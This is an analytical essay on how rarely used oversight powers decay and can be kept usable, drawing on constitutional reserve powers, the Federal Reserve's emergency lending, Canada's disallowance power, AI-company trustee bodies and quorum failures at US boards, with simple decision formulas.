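# Keeping rarely used oversight powers competent, informed and legitimate

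## What rarely used oversight powers are and how disuse weakens them

An oversight power is a right to check, stop or replace the people who run an organisation. Most such powers are used regularly. Auditors examine accounts every year, for example, and inspectors visit factories. A few are meant for situations that may arise once in a generation or not at all, so their holders can serve a full term without having to make a decision. The person or body that holds the power is the *overseer*. The government, company or agency subject to it is the *overseen organisation*, and the condition that permits or requires the overseer to step in is the *trigger*.

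The oldest examples are in constitutions. A *reserve power* is one that a head of state may use in exceptional cases without ministers' advice or against it. In *Parliament, the Executive and ViceRegal Reserve Powers*, the constitutional lawyer Twomey describes a case from Tuvalu in 2012–13. A government that had lost its majority put off a by-election for six months and then did not reconvene parliament, so that nobody could move a vote of no confidence. The governor-general, who represents the monarch there, summoned parliament against the prime minister's wishes. The prime minister advised the Queen to dismiss the governor-general, but the governor-general dismissed the prime minister before the palace acted. Parliament met again and voted against the dismissed government, and a new government took office.

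A *dormant emergency authority* is an emergency legal power that its holder has not used for years, or ever. In "unusual and exigent" circumstances, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, may lend to businesses that are not banks. It made such loans during the Depression and then none until 2008.

A *trustee body* is a group without a financial stake that holds power over an organisation to protect its stated purpose. The AI company Anthropic has one, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The nearest counterpart at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model and sits within the non-profit that controls the business.

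### What an overseer needs

Suppose a charity owns a chemicals firm and may remove the firm's directors if a plant becomes dangerous. Independent test results show the charity's trustees that one plant is plainly dangerous, so they announce that they are dismissing the directors. But the staff and the bank see the trustees as well-meaning outsiders, so the directors keep giving orders and everyone keeps following them. The trustees have the facts but lack *legitimacy*, which is acceptance, by those who must comply, that the overseer is entitled to decide. A legal right to decide is no substitute for that acceptance. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but he was back four days later.

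Suppose instead that everyone would obey the trustees, but the trustees see only a quarterly presentation that the directors write. They will approve it every quarter. Their good reputation makes matters worse, because the directors can point to the approval of people whom everyone trusts.

Competence is often a clerical matter, and it is easier to overlook because it sounds like a matter of talent. Suppose the charity's deed requires four trustees for a valid decision, and two of the five seats have been empty since the spring. The trustees lack a *quorum*, the smallest number of members who can lawfully decide, so they cannot use their test results or reputation to remove the directors.

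### Who decides in practice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why the respected but ignorant overseer behaves as it does. It separates *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) can carry out one project from a list, or none. At least one project is so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each of them can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth, and learns either everything or nothing. The principal learns everything with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*.

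If the principal finds out, she picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent finds out, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. Here *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. She accepts, because his proposal is probably worth something and a guess of her own might be a disaster. Her expected payoff is therefore

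*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her effort.*

The middle term covers the cases in which she has the right to decide but he makes the decision. If, for illustration, she is informed one time in five and he is informed nine times in ten, she decides in 20 percent of cases and he decides in 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), even though she has full formal authority in every case. In the remaining 8 percent, neither is informed and nothing happens.

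In Aghion and Tirole's model, the overseer keeps looking until a little more effort is no longer worth its return, which is *(1 − αe)B*. She therefore looks less when she trusts the agent more (a high *α*) and when the agent is more diligent (a high *e*). Aghion and Tirole were writing mostly about firms, but the result is awkward for any overseer that has had a quiet decade. A capable organisation that behaves well gives its overseer a sensible reason to stop paying attention, so the overseer will know least when the organisation's conduct changes.

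Urgency also reduces checking. In a version of the model where the principal can investigate only after the proposal arrives, a shorter deadline makes her check less thoroughly, and she skips the check altogether if she trusts the agent enough. Aghion and Tirole give the example of the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. Holders of rarely used powers nearly always have to act in a hurry, so they are in the same position unless they got involved earlier.

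A principal's right to overrule an agent can also reduce the information the agent shares. When their interests differ enough, the agent does better by withholding what he knows, because a well-informed principal would overrule him. An agent whom nobody can overrule doesn't have this reason to withhold information, at least in the basic model.

Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed principal can still refuse to approve anything until the agent produces verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful project. That works if the agent needs her approval beforehand. Most reserve powers and trustee bodies more closely resemble what they call contingent delegation, where the agent goes ahead without asking and the principal can stop him later only with great difficulty, as in impeachment. An overseer in that position has no approval to withhold, so she needs another way to find out whether a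 project is harmful.

Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out legitimacy almost entirely and assumes that the agent complies once the principal overrules him. But they start from Herbert Simon's older definition of authority, which allows for refusal, since a worker accepts a boss's choice only if it falls within the worker's "area of acceptance". When a boss gives orders daily, both sides know roughly where that area ends, but after thirty years without an order they may have to guess.

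### What non-use can mean

Using one of these powers leaves an extensive record, as Sir John Kerr's dismissal of the Australian government did in 1975, but not using one leaves hardly any. Non-use also has two opposite explanations.

One reason a power may go unused is that the threat of using it works. Contingent delegation predicts long periods without intervention. If stepping in is burdensome, a sensible principal lets small losses pass and acts only against large ones, and an agent who knows this avoids causing large ones. Weingast and Moran made this argument in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) about the US Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection. They argued that effective control would also lead to few hearings on the agencies and members of Congress who knew little about them, so these signs, which critics had cited, did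 not show that the agencies ran themselves. The more effective the threat, the less often Congress has to act on it. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, likewise attributes the force of oversight hearings to an implicit threat of legislative sanctions.

The number of hearings fitted both theories, so Weingast and Moran looked for evidence that would fit only one. They compared the cases the commission brought between 1964 and 1976 with the ratings that a liberal pressure group, Americans for Democratic Action, gave to members of the Senate subcommittee in charge of the commission. When the subcommittee's ratings were high, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses. The 1976 election replaced most of the subcommittee,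 and its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979. The commission carried on with the cases it already had, and in 1979 Congress punished it with hostile hearings, followed by curbs on its powers.

This is decent evidence that Congress was in control during the quiet years. But it covers only one agency, as they concede, and public support for consumer protection could have influenced both senators and commissioners. Congress could also use budgets and appointments every year. A body whose only power is dismissal, and which has never used it, cannot assume that its own quiet years show control.

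Governments in the Westminster tradition almost never advise a governor-general to refuse assent to a bill that parliament has passed against their wishes. Twomey finds one clear example, from New Zealand in 1877, when the governor rejected such advice and held back assent to a spending bill until the premier gave way. Twomey thinks such advice has been rare since then partly because ministers cannot be sure it would succeed and can see that giving it might bring them down.

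The other explanation is decay. Canada's federal cabinet, acting through the governor general, may annul a provincial law within a year of receiving it. Dalwood (2024), in *Original Powers*, counts the laws disallowed this way: 65 between 1867 and 1896, 31 between 1896 and 1920, 16 between 1920 and 1943, and none since. Most scholars now regard the power as obsolete. It shows what can happen to a power that remains in law, although it is neither a reserve power nor an emergency authority. The constitutional scholar Richard Albert, whose theory Dalwood sets out, calls the process *desuetude*. It requires that political actors have left the power unused for a long time, done so consciously, and repudiated it in public. The text then survives, but relying on it becomes politically intolerable. Meanwhile, another institution takes over the work, as the courts did in Canada.

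Dalwood, who wants the federal cabinet to use disallowance against provincial laws on transgender youth, disputes that the power is dead. Federal negotiators offered to abolish it in 1971, later withdrew the offer, and left the power in place in the 1981 settlement, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was repudiated. This seems a fair point about the law, and the Supreme Court held in 1938 that the power still existed. It is weaker evidence that a province would obey, because if nearly every expert believes a power is dead, a province that defies it will have many respected experts on its side.

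American lawyers describe the worry as "use it or lose it", a phrase that The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Two Edges of Tradition* applies to powers a government has but does not exercise. Albert (2018), in *The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause*, put another Canadian power in the same category, the clause that lets legislatures override certain constitutional rights. But the loss need not be permanent. Saskatchewan invoked the clause in 2023, and in November 2026 the Government of Alberta welcomed a ruling from Canada's highest court in favour of its use, in the ministerial statement *Supreme Court upholds notwithstanding clause* (2026). Governments wanted the clause badly enough to accept the drawbacks of reviving it, but a trustee body with no voters and no revenue may find that harder.

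An outsider can judge whether an overseer's power to overrule is still a working threat by checking dated records to see whether she had the facts when she approved each decision. Counting how often she has overruled someone is not enough, because agents censor themselves by dropping proposals they expect to lose, as Aghion and Tirole point out. They also distinguish forbearance, where a principal knows what is going on and lets a minor matter pass, from rubber-stamping, where she does not know. Both produce a string of approvals.

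Recorded warnings are better evidence. In November 1987 the premier of Queensland, Sir Joh Bjelke-Petersen, had lost the support of his own party, and the governor warned him that he might not be reappointed if he resigned in the hope of it. The governor already had a legal opinion, from the previous month, on what to do if the premier asked for an election instead. Twomey's account shows that the governor was watching, had prepared, and expected his warning to matter, though it was never tested and may have been a bluff.

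Changed proposals are also evidence that an oversight power has an effect, though it matters what changed. When Malcolm Fraser asked for an election for both houses of the Australian parliament in 1983, the governor-general, Sir Ninian Stephen, asked him for further advice on whether parliament had become unworkable. Fraser supplied it and got his election. Stephen's request had a real but modest effect, because it improved the reasons for the decision without changing the decision itself. Twomey read the file in the National Archives more than thirty years later. Such evidence tends to be confidential when it matters most, so an overseer that wants outsiders to believe in its power has to decide what to show them.

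The people who hold a power can rehearse using it in an *exercise*, where they work through an invented crisis without waiting for a real dispute. A completed exercise can show that members answer the telephone, find a quorum and understand the issue they must decide. It is much weaker evidence that others would obey their decision, because nobody in an exercise has anything to lose by complying.

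### A readiness calculation

To succeed, an overseer must notice the trigger, assemble a quorum, understand the situation, decide lawfully, and be obeyed, in that order. Its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Chance at each step | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 at every step | 0.59 |
| 0.8 at every step | 0.33 |
| One step at 0.3, the others at 0.9 | 0.20 |
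| The weak step doubled to 0.6, the others at 0.9 | 0.39 |
| The weak step left at 0.3, one other step made perfect | 0.22 |
| The weak step left at 0.3, all four others made perfect | 0.30 |

An overseer with a 0.9 chance of success at each of the five steps still fails about two times in five. To succeed nine times in ten, it would need about 0.98 at every step. The second row is the most worrying in idle years, because a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 is small enough to go unnoticed at any single step, yet across all five it nearly halves the overall chance of success.

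When one step is weak, it limits the result more than any other step. Doubling it doubles the result, while perfecting a step that already stands at 0.9 adds about two percentage points. Even perfecting all four of the other steps helps less than doubling the weak one. Yet oversight bodies tend to work on what they already do well. A board full of lawyers may redraft its procedures for the third time without asking how it would learn of a problem.

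Each figure is conditional on the steps before it. The 0.9 for understanding means that the overseer understands nine in ten of the cases where it has noticed the trigger and mustered a quorum. Multiplying overall averages instead can give a badly wrong result. Suppose half of all crises are obvious and half are obscure, and the overseer notices and understands all of the obvious ones and none of the obscure ones. Its averages for noticing and understanding are both 0.5, which multiply to 0.25, but it completes both steps half the time because it understands every crisis it notices.

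The same dependence complicates repairs, because a change that helps one step can weaken another. Cutting the quorum from four members to two makes the second step easier, but staff who would have obeyed four trustees may balk at an order from two, which would make obedience, the last step, less likely.

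## Writing the power: permitted acts, triggers, thresholds and overrides

An overseer's chances of handling a crisis well depend partly on the people who drafted its powers, who may have left long before the crisis. They decided which acts the overseer may take, what permits or requires those acts, how many members must agree, and who can undo the result.

### A ladder of acts

An overseer can, in rising order of force, ask a question, give a warning, require an outside review, delay a decision, halt an activity or remove the leaders. Heads of state and their representatives have used both the mildest and the strongest of these powers. Sir Ninian Stephen, governor-general of Australia, asked Prime Minister Malcolm Fraser for more advice, the governor of Queensland warned his premier, and the governor-general of Tuvalu dismissed a prime minister.

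The middle rungs were useful in New South Wales in 1927. According to Twomey, the premier, Jack Lang, wanted the governor to agree secretly to an election so that he could pressure his own cabinet. The governor refused to act in secret. He consulted the chief justice and then put the request to the full Executive Council, the formal meeting of ministers. Only Lang and possibly one other minister supported it, so the governor did not have to set his own judgment against the premier's. He delayed the election until new electoral rolls were ready, and encouraged Lang to resign and form a new ministry in the meantime.

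Delay alone can be enough. Twomey thinks that if Sir Joh Bjelke-Petersen had asked for an election in 1987 against his party's wishes, the governor of Queensland could have delayed his answer, and political pressure would soon have settled the matter.

### The threshold for acting

Every act costs something, so an overseer needs to know how likely a harm must be before an act is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance of harm if nobody steps in, *L* the size of the loss, *e* the share of that loss the act would avert, and *C* the cost of acting. An overseer who does nothing faces an expected loss of *pL*. One who acts pays *C* for certain and still faces *p(1 − e)L*. Acting is better when

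*C + p(1 − e)L < pL*, which simplifies to *p × e × L > C*.

The threshold for *p* is therefore *C/(eL)*. Suppose halting a project costs 100, the feared loss is 10,000, and a halt would avert half of that loss (*e* = 0.5). The threshold is 100/5,000, or 2 percent, so the overseer should halt the project even if the chance of harm is only 3 percent. If staff may ignore the order and *e* falls to 0.25, the threshold doubles to 4 percent. An overseer with poor standing, whose orders are more likely to be ignored, therefore has to be surer of a danger before it acts than a respected one does.

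The formula is easy to abuse. An overseer who believes *L* is enormous can justify nearly any act even when *p* is tiny, and outsiders can seldom check either number. *C* is easy to understate, because it should include the damage a false alarm does to the overseer's standing in the next crisis. The formula is more useful for showing why an overseer needs more than one kind of act. The costs and shares below are invented, and the loss is 10,000 throughout.

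| Act | Cost | Share of loss averted | Better than doing nothing if *p* is above | Better than the act in the row above if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2% | – |
| Warn | 4 | 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Require outside review | 15 | 0.20 | 0.75% | 1.1% |
| Delay | 40 | 0.30 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Halt | 100 | 0.50 | 2% | 3% |
| Remove leaders | 600 | 0.60 | 10% | 50% |

At a 5 percent chance of harm, a body with all six acts would halt the project. A body that can only remove the leaders should do nothing, because removal is not worthwhile until the chance reaches 10 percent. Between 10 and 50 percent, this body has good reason to remove the leaders, since that is better than doing nothing, but a halt would be better still. Its members may be acting sensibly throughout, yet the body does nothing about dangers that a milder act could have reduced, and then acts too drastically.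 The same pattern appears whenever removal has far greater downsides than a halt and averts only a little more harm.

The table leaves out another advantage of the milder acts. Asking a question can produce evidence that raises or lowers *p* before the overseer has to choose anything more drastic.

### Waiting for evidence

Waiting makes sense if the evidence is likely to arrive before the harm does. Suppose that waiting would settle for certain whether the danger is real, but that acting late would avert only a share *f* of the loss, where acting now would avert *e*. Acting now gains *peL − C*. Waiting gains *p(fL − C)*, because the overseer then pays *C* only if the danger is real. Waiting is better when

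*(1 − p)C > p(e − f)L*.

The left side is the cost saved if the alarm is false, and the right side is the protection lost if it is true. For the halt that costs 100 and averts half of a loss of 10,000, an overseer facing a 4 percent chance of harm should wait as long as *f* stays above 0.26. At 20 percent, *f* has to stay above 0.46, so waiting is justified only if it loses very little protection. Real evidence is rarely conclusive, which makes waiting less attractive than these figures suggest, and some evidence arrives only with the harm itself, when *f* is zero. A power to delay is valuable because pausing a project can keep *f* close to *e* while the overseer finds out more.

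Some Australian states have written a waiting period into law. After a vote of no confidence, Twomey explains, the government has eight days to win back the house's confidence before the governor takes any step towards dissolving the house. Such votes can be accidents. Arthur Meighen's government in Canada fell by one vote in 1926 because a member broke a pairing agreement, under which members on opposite sides both abstain. He claimed that he had dozed off and voted by mistake. Eight days should be enough to tell an accidental defeat from a real loss of support.

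### Fixed triggers, discretion and principles

A fixed trigger is a condition that anyone can check, such as a lost vote or a failed safety test. A discretionary trigger leaves the overseer to judge whether a condition is met, such as whether circumstances are exceptional. A fixed trigger makes it easier for the overseer to recognise when it may act and harder for critics to accuse it of inventing a crisis. But the overseen organisation also knows exactly what to avoid. Tuvalu's government, for example, avoided a confidence vote by keeping parliament from meeting.

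Even precise drafting leaves room for judgment. Section 57 of Australia's constitution sets detailed conditions for dissolving both houses of parliament, and courts can enforce them. Lawyers still disagree about whether meeting the conditions is enough. Sir Samuel Griffith, an early chief justice, held that the governor-general must also be satisfied that parliament has become unworkable. The jurist H. V. Evatt held that the governor-general had no discretion once the conditions were met. Governor-General Stephen wrote in his file note on the 1983 election that he did not have to choose between these views, because he was satisfied that parliament was unworkable.

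A reasonable compromise is a fixed trigger that requires the overseer to meet but lets it decide what to do. A failed safety test, for example, could require trustees to meet within 48 hours and record a decision, even if they decide to do nothing. A separate discretionary power would cover dangers that the drafters did not foresee.

Drafters usually list the permitted acts. Twomey objects to a similar habit in constitutional law. She says that in 1975 lawyers put some powers in a "reserve powers box", left others out, and had only irregular precedents for deciding when to use those inside. She would ask whether using a power in a particular case supports constitutional principles, mainly responsible government (ministers hold office only with parliament's confidence) and representative government (the people's elected representatives decide).

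Twomey's approach can give opposite answers about the same act. In Western Australia in 1971 and Tuvalu in 2012–13, governments that had lost their majorities wanted parliament not to sit until after a by-election. A list would show only whether the governor had the power to refuse. Twomey also considers why the government wanted the pause. In Western Australia, the speaker had died, the seat was safe and the government did not delay the by-election, so the governor had good reason to agree. Tuvalu's government was using the vacancy to avoid a vote.

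Principles can also cover situations that no list would include. In 2016 Australia's High Court heard a challenge to the federal electoral law after parliament had been dissolved. Striking down the whole law would have left the country with no law for electing a parliament and no parliament to pass one. Twomey argues that the governor-general could then have recalled the old parliament to fix the law, because necessity would have justified the steps needed to restore constitutional government. The challenge failed, so this argument was not tested.

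But principles can conflict, as when a bill passes in breach of a constitutional rule that the courts refuse to enforce because they regard it as parliament's internal business. The rule of law is then a reason for the governor-general to refuse assent, while the separation of powers is a reason to leave the bill's validity to judges, even though they will not rule on it. Twomey concedes that there is no authoritative answer. Her approach also depends on everyone understanding the principles in the same way, which is more plausible in an old parliamentary system than in a new company. A director dismissed by a trustee body will ask which clause permits it, so the body needs a list of permitted acts, with a statement of purpose to guide their use.

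### Votes and overrides

Requiring more votes reduces false alarms but blocks more justified action. Suppose each of five trustees recognises a real danger four times in five, and wrongly sees danger in one harmless case in five. If they judge independently and need three votes to act, they miss 6 percent of real dangers and raise a false alarm in 6 percent of harmless cases. If they need four votes, false alarms fall to under 1 percent, but they miss 26 percent of real dangers. If one seat is then empty, all four remaining trustees must agree, and they miss 59 percent. Trustees who read the same briefing tend to be wrong together, so extra votes protect against error less than in this example.

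More drastic acts should require larger majorities. Any single member should be able to ask a question, since a needless one does almost no harm. Removing the leaders may justify requiring four votes out of five. The drafter should also state whether empty seats count towards the total.

An *override* is any way others can block or reverse the overseer's act, or abolish its power. It can come before the act, as with a rule that someone else must consent, or afterwards, as when Canada's Parliament revokes a declaration under the Emergencies Act. Owners may also be able to change the overseer's powers, which is why the override clauses in Anthropic's charter matter.

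When two officials can each remove the other, speed can decide who wins. In Tuvalu, where the prime minister and governor-general each tried to do this, the governor-general had the advantage, because a governor-general's dismissal of a prime minister takes effect at once. The palace acts slowly on a prime minister's advice to remove a governor-general, and discards the advice if the prime minister has left office by then. A drafter who wants a power to survive a dispute should make the override slower than the power, or suspend the override while an intervention is under way. Some override should remain, so that someone can correct an overseer who is wrong.

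Sometimes the overseen organisation can undo a decision without any legal override. In New South Wales in 1911, a Labor government lost its majority when two of its members resigned their seats. The lieutenant-governor, Sir William Cullen, refused the government's request to suspend parliament until the by-elections. The government then resigned because one of its leaders, William Holman, calculated that the opposition could not govern. Holman was right, and Cullen had to reinstate the government and grant the suspension. An overseer who can refuse a request needs a plan for what to do if the other side quits in response.

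### The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed make emergency loans to businesses that are not banks. Congress has rewritten it more than once, so it is a good case for studying what difference the wording of a power makes.

Thousands of American banks failed in the early years of the Depression, and Fed officials worried that sound businesses could no longer borrow. One official, Charles Hamlin, told the chair of the Senate's banking committee that he firmly believed, but could not prove, that many merchants could not get loans. Congress added the section in July 1932. It set four conditions: "unusual and exigent circumstances", the votes of at least five members of the Federal Reserve Board, acceptable collateral (assets the lender can take if the borrower does not repay), and proof that the borrower could not get adequate credit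 elsewhere.

The Board authorised lending five days later and renewed the authorisation every six months until July 1936. Wheelock, in *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, counts 123 loans totalling $1.5 million, the largest for $300,000. He thinks the programme stayed small because the Fed charged these borrowers more than it charged its member banks, and because Congress created cheaper ways to borrow from the Fed in 1933 and 1934.

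The Fed made no more loans under the section for about seventy years, although the Board activated the power in 1966 and 1969 in case savings institutions and some banks needed credit. According to the Cato Institute, the section seemed defunct by the end of the Depression. In 1991, as part of a law that was supposed to shrink the financial safety net, Congress removed words that the Fed had read as requiring the same kind of collateral it took from banks. This opened the way to large loans.

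The Fed's lending under the section peaked at $710 billion in November 2008, far more than anyone in 1932 is likely to have envisaged. The scale and variety of the loans led Sastry (2018) to study the legislative history to find out what Congress had originally intended.

The most disputed decision was the Fed's refusal to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The Fed had rescued another investment bank, Bear Stearns, in March, and it also rescued the insurer AIG in September. The Fed's chair, Ben Bernanke, later said that Lehman's collateral fell well short of the loan it needed, so a rescue would have broken the law. The section required a loan to be "secured to the satisfaction of the Reserve Bank", and the Board's general counsel took this to mean that "you have to be pretty confident you will be repaid."

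Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, argues that the Fed had the authority to save Lehman and that doubts about its authority were not why it refused. He puts Lehman's assets and liabilities at about $570 billion each, on realistic valuations. Of the liabilities, $115 billion was unsecured debt not due for at least a year. Even if every other creditor had demanded cash at once, Lehman would have needed $455 billion and could have offered $570 billion in collateral. Ball estimates that it would have needed much less, about $88 billion, to survive for weeks or months. Lehman had at least $131 billion of assets of the kinds the Fed was already accepting as collateral from other investment banks through a lending programme.

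Ball also searched records of officials' discussions before the bankruptcy. Fed staff had studied Lehman's shortage of cash for months, but he found little discussion of its collateral and none of legal obstacles under section 13(3). Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds", partly because investors had had time to prepare. He first mentioned inadequate collateral two weeks after that. In 2010 he said he regretted not being more straightforward in his first testimony. The official commission investigating the crisis then asked him for the dollar value of the collateral shortfall, and he did not supply it.

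Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* doubts that Lehman was solvent, that the Fed could lend to an insolvent firm, and that a rescue would have limited the crisis. Ball accepts that solvency was a close call, with Lehman's net worth between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion, but notes that the section did not then require borrowers to be solvent. Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* goes further, presenting the argument that the section was no real barrier because its terms were broad and courts had no obvious way to review a loan.

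Ball is more convincing about the officials' reasons than about the collateral. His figures depend on valuing nearly $600 billion of assets in the middle of a panic, and the law required the collateral to satisfy the Reserve Bank at the time, not an economist eight years later. But if officials had refused the loan because the collateral fell short, they should have been able to say by how much. A rule requiring the Fed to record its reasons for refusing a loan would have prevented much of the argument.

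The loans that the Fed did make were unpopular, although it lost no money on them. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act allowed such loans only through programmes open to many firms, and required the Treasury secretary to approve each programme in advance. A rescue designed for a single firm, like the one for Bear Stearns, would now be illegal. The approval rule also brings the law closer to what Ball thinks happened in 2008, when the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, largely decided what to do about Lehman even though the law gave that decision to the Fed alone.

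Some members of Congress still thought the Fed had too much discretion. The Congressional Research Service (2015) describes new bills on the subject and a disagreement over whether the Fed should use the section to help struggling states and cities. The 2010 limits had narrowed the power, but the Fed could still use it during the pandemic in 2020 to set up programmes that supported lending to cities as well as companies.

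### Whether disuse can end a power

When the Federal Reserve used its section 13(3) lending power in 2008, people argued about the power's limits, but hardly anyone doubted that it still existed. Canada's disallowance power was reportedly last used in 1943, and people now disagree about whether the federal government can still use it at all.

A province's lieutenant governor, who represents the Crown there, sends each new law to the governor general. If the federal cabinet disallows (annuls) the law, the annulment takes effect when the lieutenant governor announces it. The constitution doesn't specify what should trigger disallowance, so cabinets supplied their own reasons. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Disallowance* mentions laws that cabinets considered unconstitutional, against the interest of the Dominion (Canada as a whole), or "contrary to reason, justice and natural equity". It gives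 a total of 112 disallowed laws. Dalwood gives 121, although the figures Dalwood quotes for each period also add up to 112.

Use of the power became rare after 1911 but revived briefly after Alberta elected the Social Credit party in 1935, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reservation and Disallowance* (2019). The last law disallowed, in 1943, was an Alberta ban on selling land to "enemy aliens" or to Hutterites, members of a Christian communal group.

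Richard Albert's conditions for desuetude help explain why the Fed's power was easier to revive. Section 13(3) had long been unused, but the Fed and Congress had neither consciously abandoned it nor publicly repudiated it. The Board had activated it twice in the 1960s, and Congress had amended it in 1991.

The federal government has consciously chosen not to use disallowance. In March 2026 a federal minister told the House of Commons that the power "will not be used by this government" (Lightbound, 2026). It is less clear that the power has been repudiated, since he spoke for one government and did not say that the power had ceased to exist. But in *Letter to PM Carney*, a member of Parliament called disallowance "fully in force" and urged the prime minister to use it if necessary over Alberta's laws on transgender youth (McPherson, 2025). *B.C. resident starts petition to enact Federal Disallowance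 Power* reports that a petition to use it against such laws in Alberta and Saskatchewan gathered nearly 23,000 signatures in its first two weeks (Baldwin).

The deeper disagreement is about who should judge a province's laws. The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg argued that if the federal government merely thinks a law unwise, the province can fairly reply that its own voters should decide. Dalwood largely accepts this where courts can review the law. But a province can use the notwithstanding clause to stop a court from striking a law down. Dalwood would allow disallowance in those cases, because a majority of voters cannot be relied on to protect a minority.

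The Supreme Court of Canada's recent ruling in favour of the clause, *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), complicates that argument, because several judges held that a court may still declare a shielded law inconsistent with Charter rights. Courts that can make such declarations can still do part of what Dalwood wants disallowance to do, even if the law stays in force.

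The threshold formula shows when a power is dead in practice, even if its text remains in the constitution. Long disuse makes people less likely to comply, which lowers *e*, and makes any use more shocking, which raises *C*. Once *C* exceeds *eL*, the threshold passes 100 percent, and even certainty of harm would not justify using the power. For example, a loss of 10,000, an *e* of 0.1 and a *C* of 1,500 give a threshold of 150 percent.

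But a power can be unusable in ordinary disputes and still usable in an extreme one, where *L* is far larger. The Centre for Constitutional Studies thinks disallowance is extremely unlikely to return, except perhaps to stop a province from seceding illegally. Drafters can make a new power less likely to decay in this way by requiring the overseer to reaffirm it publicly at fixed intervals, much as the Federal Reserve Board renewed its lending authorisation every six months in the 1930s. Reaffirming a power makes it harder to argue later that everyone had given it up, though it does not prove that anyone would obey.

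## Keeping seats filled with independent and knowledgeable members

Vacancies can disable an oversight body without any change in the law, and whoever makes the appointments can cause them by doing nothing.

### Two boards without a quorum

The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from US federal employees who say their agency wrongly dismissed or disciplined them. From 7 January 2017 to 3 March 2022, it had too few members to vote on cases. Appeals kept arriving, and 3,793 were waiting when new members restored the quorum, according to the board's *Lack of Quorum and the Inherited Inventory*. The board had cleared half of them by about August 2023 and all but nine by the end of March 2025, three years after the quorum was restored.

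This board is a busy tribunal, so anyone could see the effect of its empty seats by counting the cases waiting for a decision. A body that expects to act once in a generation has no such queue, and people may not notice that it lacks a quorum until it tries to act.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) checks whether US intelligence agencies respect privacy and civil liberties. It has five seats and a quorum of three. In January 2025 it had four members. On 21 January a White House official emailed two of its Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and told them to resign within two days or lose their posts. They refused, and President Trump removed them. The chair, also a Democrat, left at about the same time, in what The Record describes as a planned departure. That left one member, the Republican Beth Williams, so the board could no longer open or close projects,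 although its staff could continue work it had already approved.

In April 2026 Congress was about to decide whether to renew Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. The board's staff published a report that found the programme valuable and its recent reforms effective. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that civil liberties groups dismissed it because of who was missing from the board. One critic called it "a BethCLOB report". The staff had followed a policy for periods without a quorum, which the board adopted in October 2024 while it still had one. They also do not always side with the agencies. PCLOB's *Events and Press* summarises another staff report, which found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour. Staff can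 do the analysis, but their reports lack the standing that several members from both parties would give them.

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025, alleging that the sole purpose of the removals was "to deny the Board a quorum". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* describes what followed. On 21 May a district judge ruled the removals unlawful and ordered the board to treat both men as members. On 1 July an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended that order because it thought the government was likely to win. The law that created the board does not expressly limit the president's power to remove its members, and the court saw no reason to read a limit into it. In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade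 Commission.

The Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* for the president, by six votes to three, on 29 June 2026. The D.C. Circuit then heard the privacy board's appeal in mid-November, one of two removal disputes covered in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). The two men now have to show that Congress meant to protect them from removal and that it was allowed to. They may argue that their board only gives advice. In an earlier case, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit*, a D.C. Circuit judge suggested that the old precedent in favour of such protections might survive for purely advisory agencies. But *Slaughter* has since overruled whatever was left of that precedent.

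Even a complete victory in the lawsuit would not give the board a quorum. Felten's term ended in January 2025, and the law let him stay on only until January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but he and Williams would make only two members. The removals took effect within days, while the lawsuit has continued past the date when Felten would have had to leave anyway.

### How often a quorum exists

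Suppose a body has five seats and a quorum of three, and each seat is occupied a share *p* of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least three members are in office is

*10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵*,

where the terms cover exactly three, exactly four and all five members. If each seat is occupied 70 percent of the time, a quorum exists about 84 percent of the time. At 60 percent it exists about 68 percent of the time, and at 90 percent about 99 percent.

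The 84 percent figure is optimistic because real vacancies cluster. The same people usually make all the appointments, so one quarrel or one inattentive government holds up every seat. Members appointed at the same time also finish at the same time, and some resign together in protest. The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) described an earlier case at the privacy board, whose staff were preparing for the loss of a quorum. It noted that the two parties' failure to cooperate had stalled appointments under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama.

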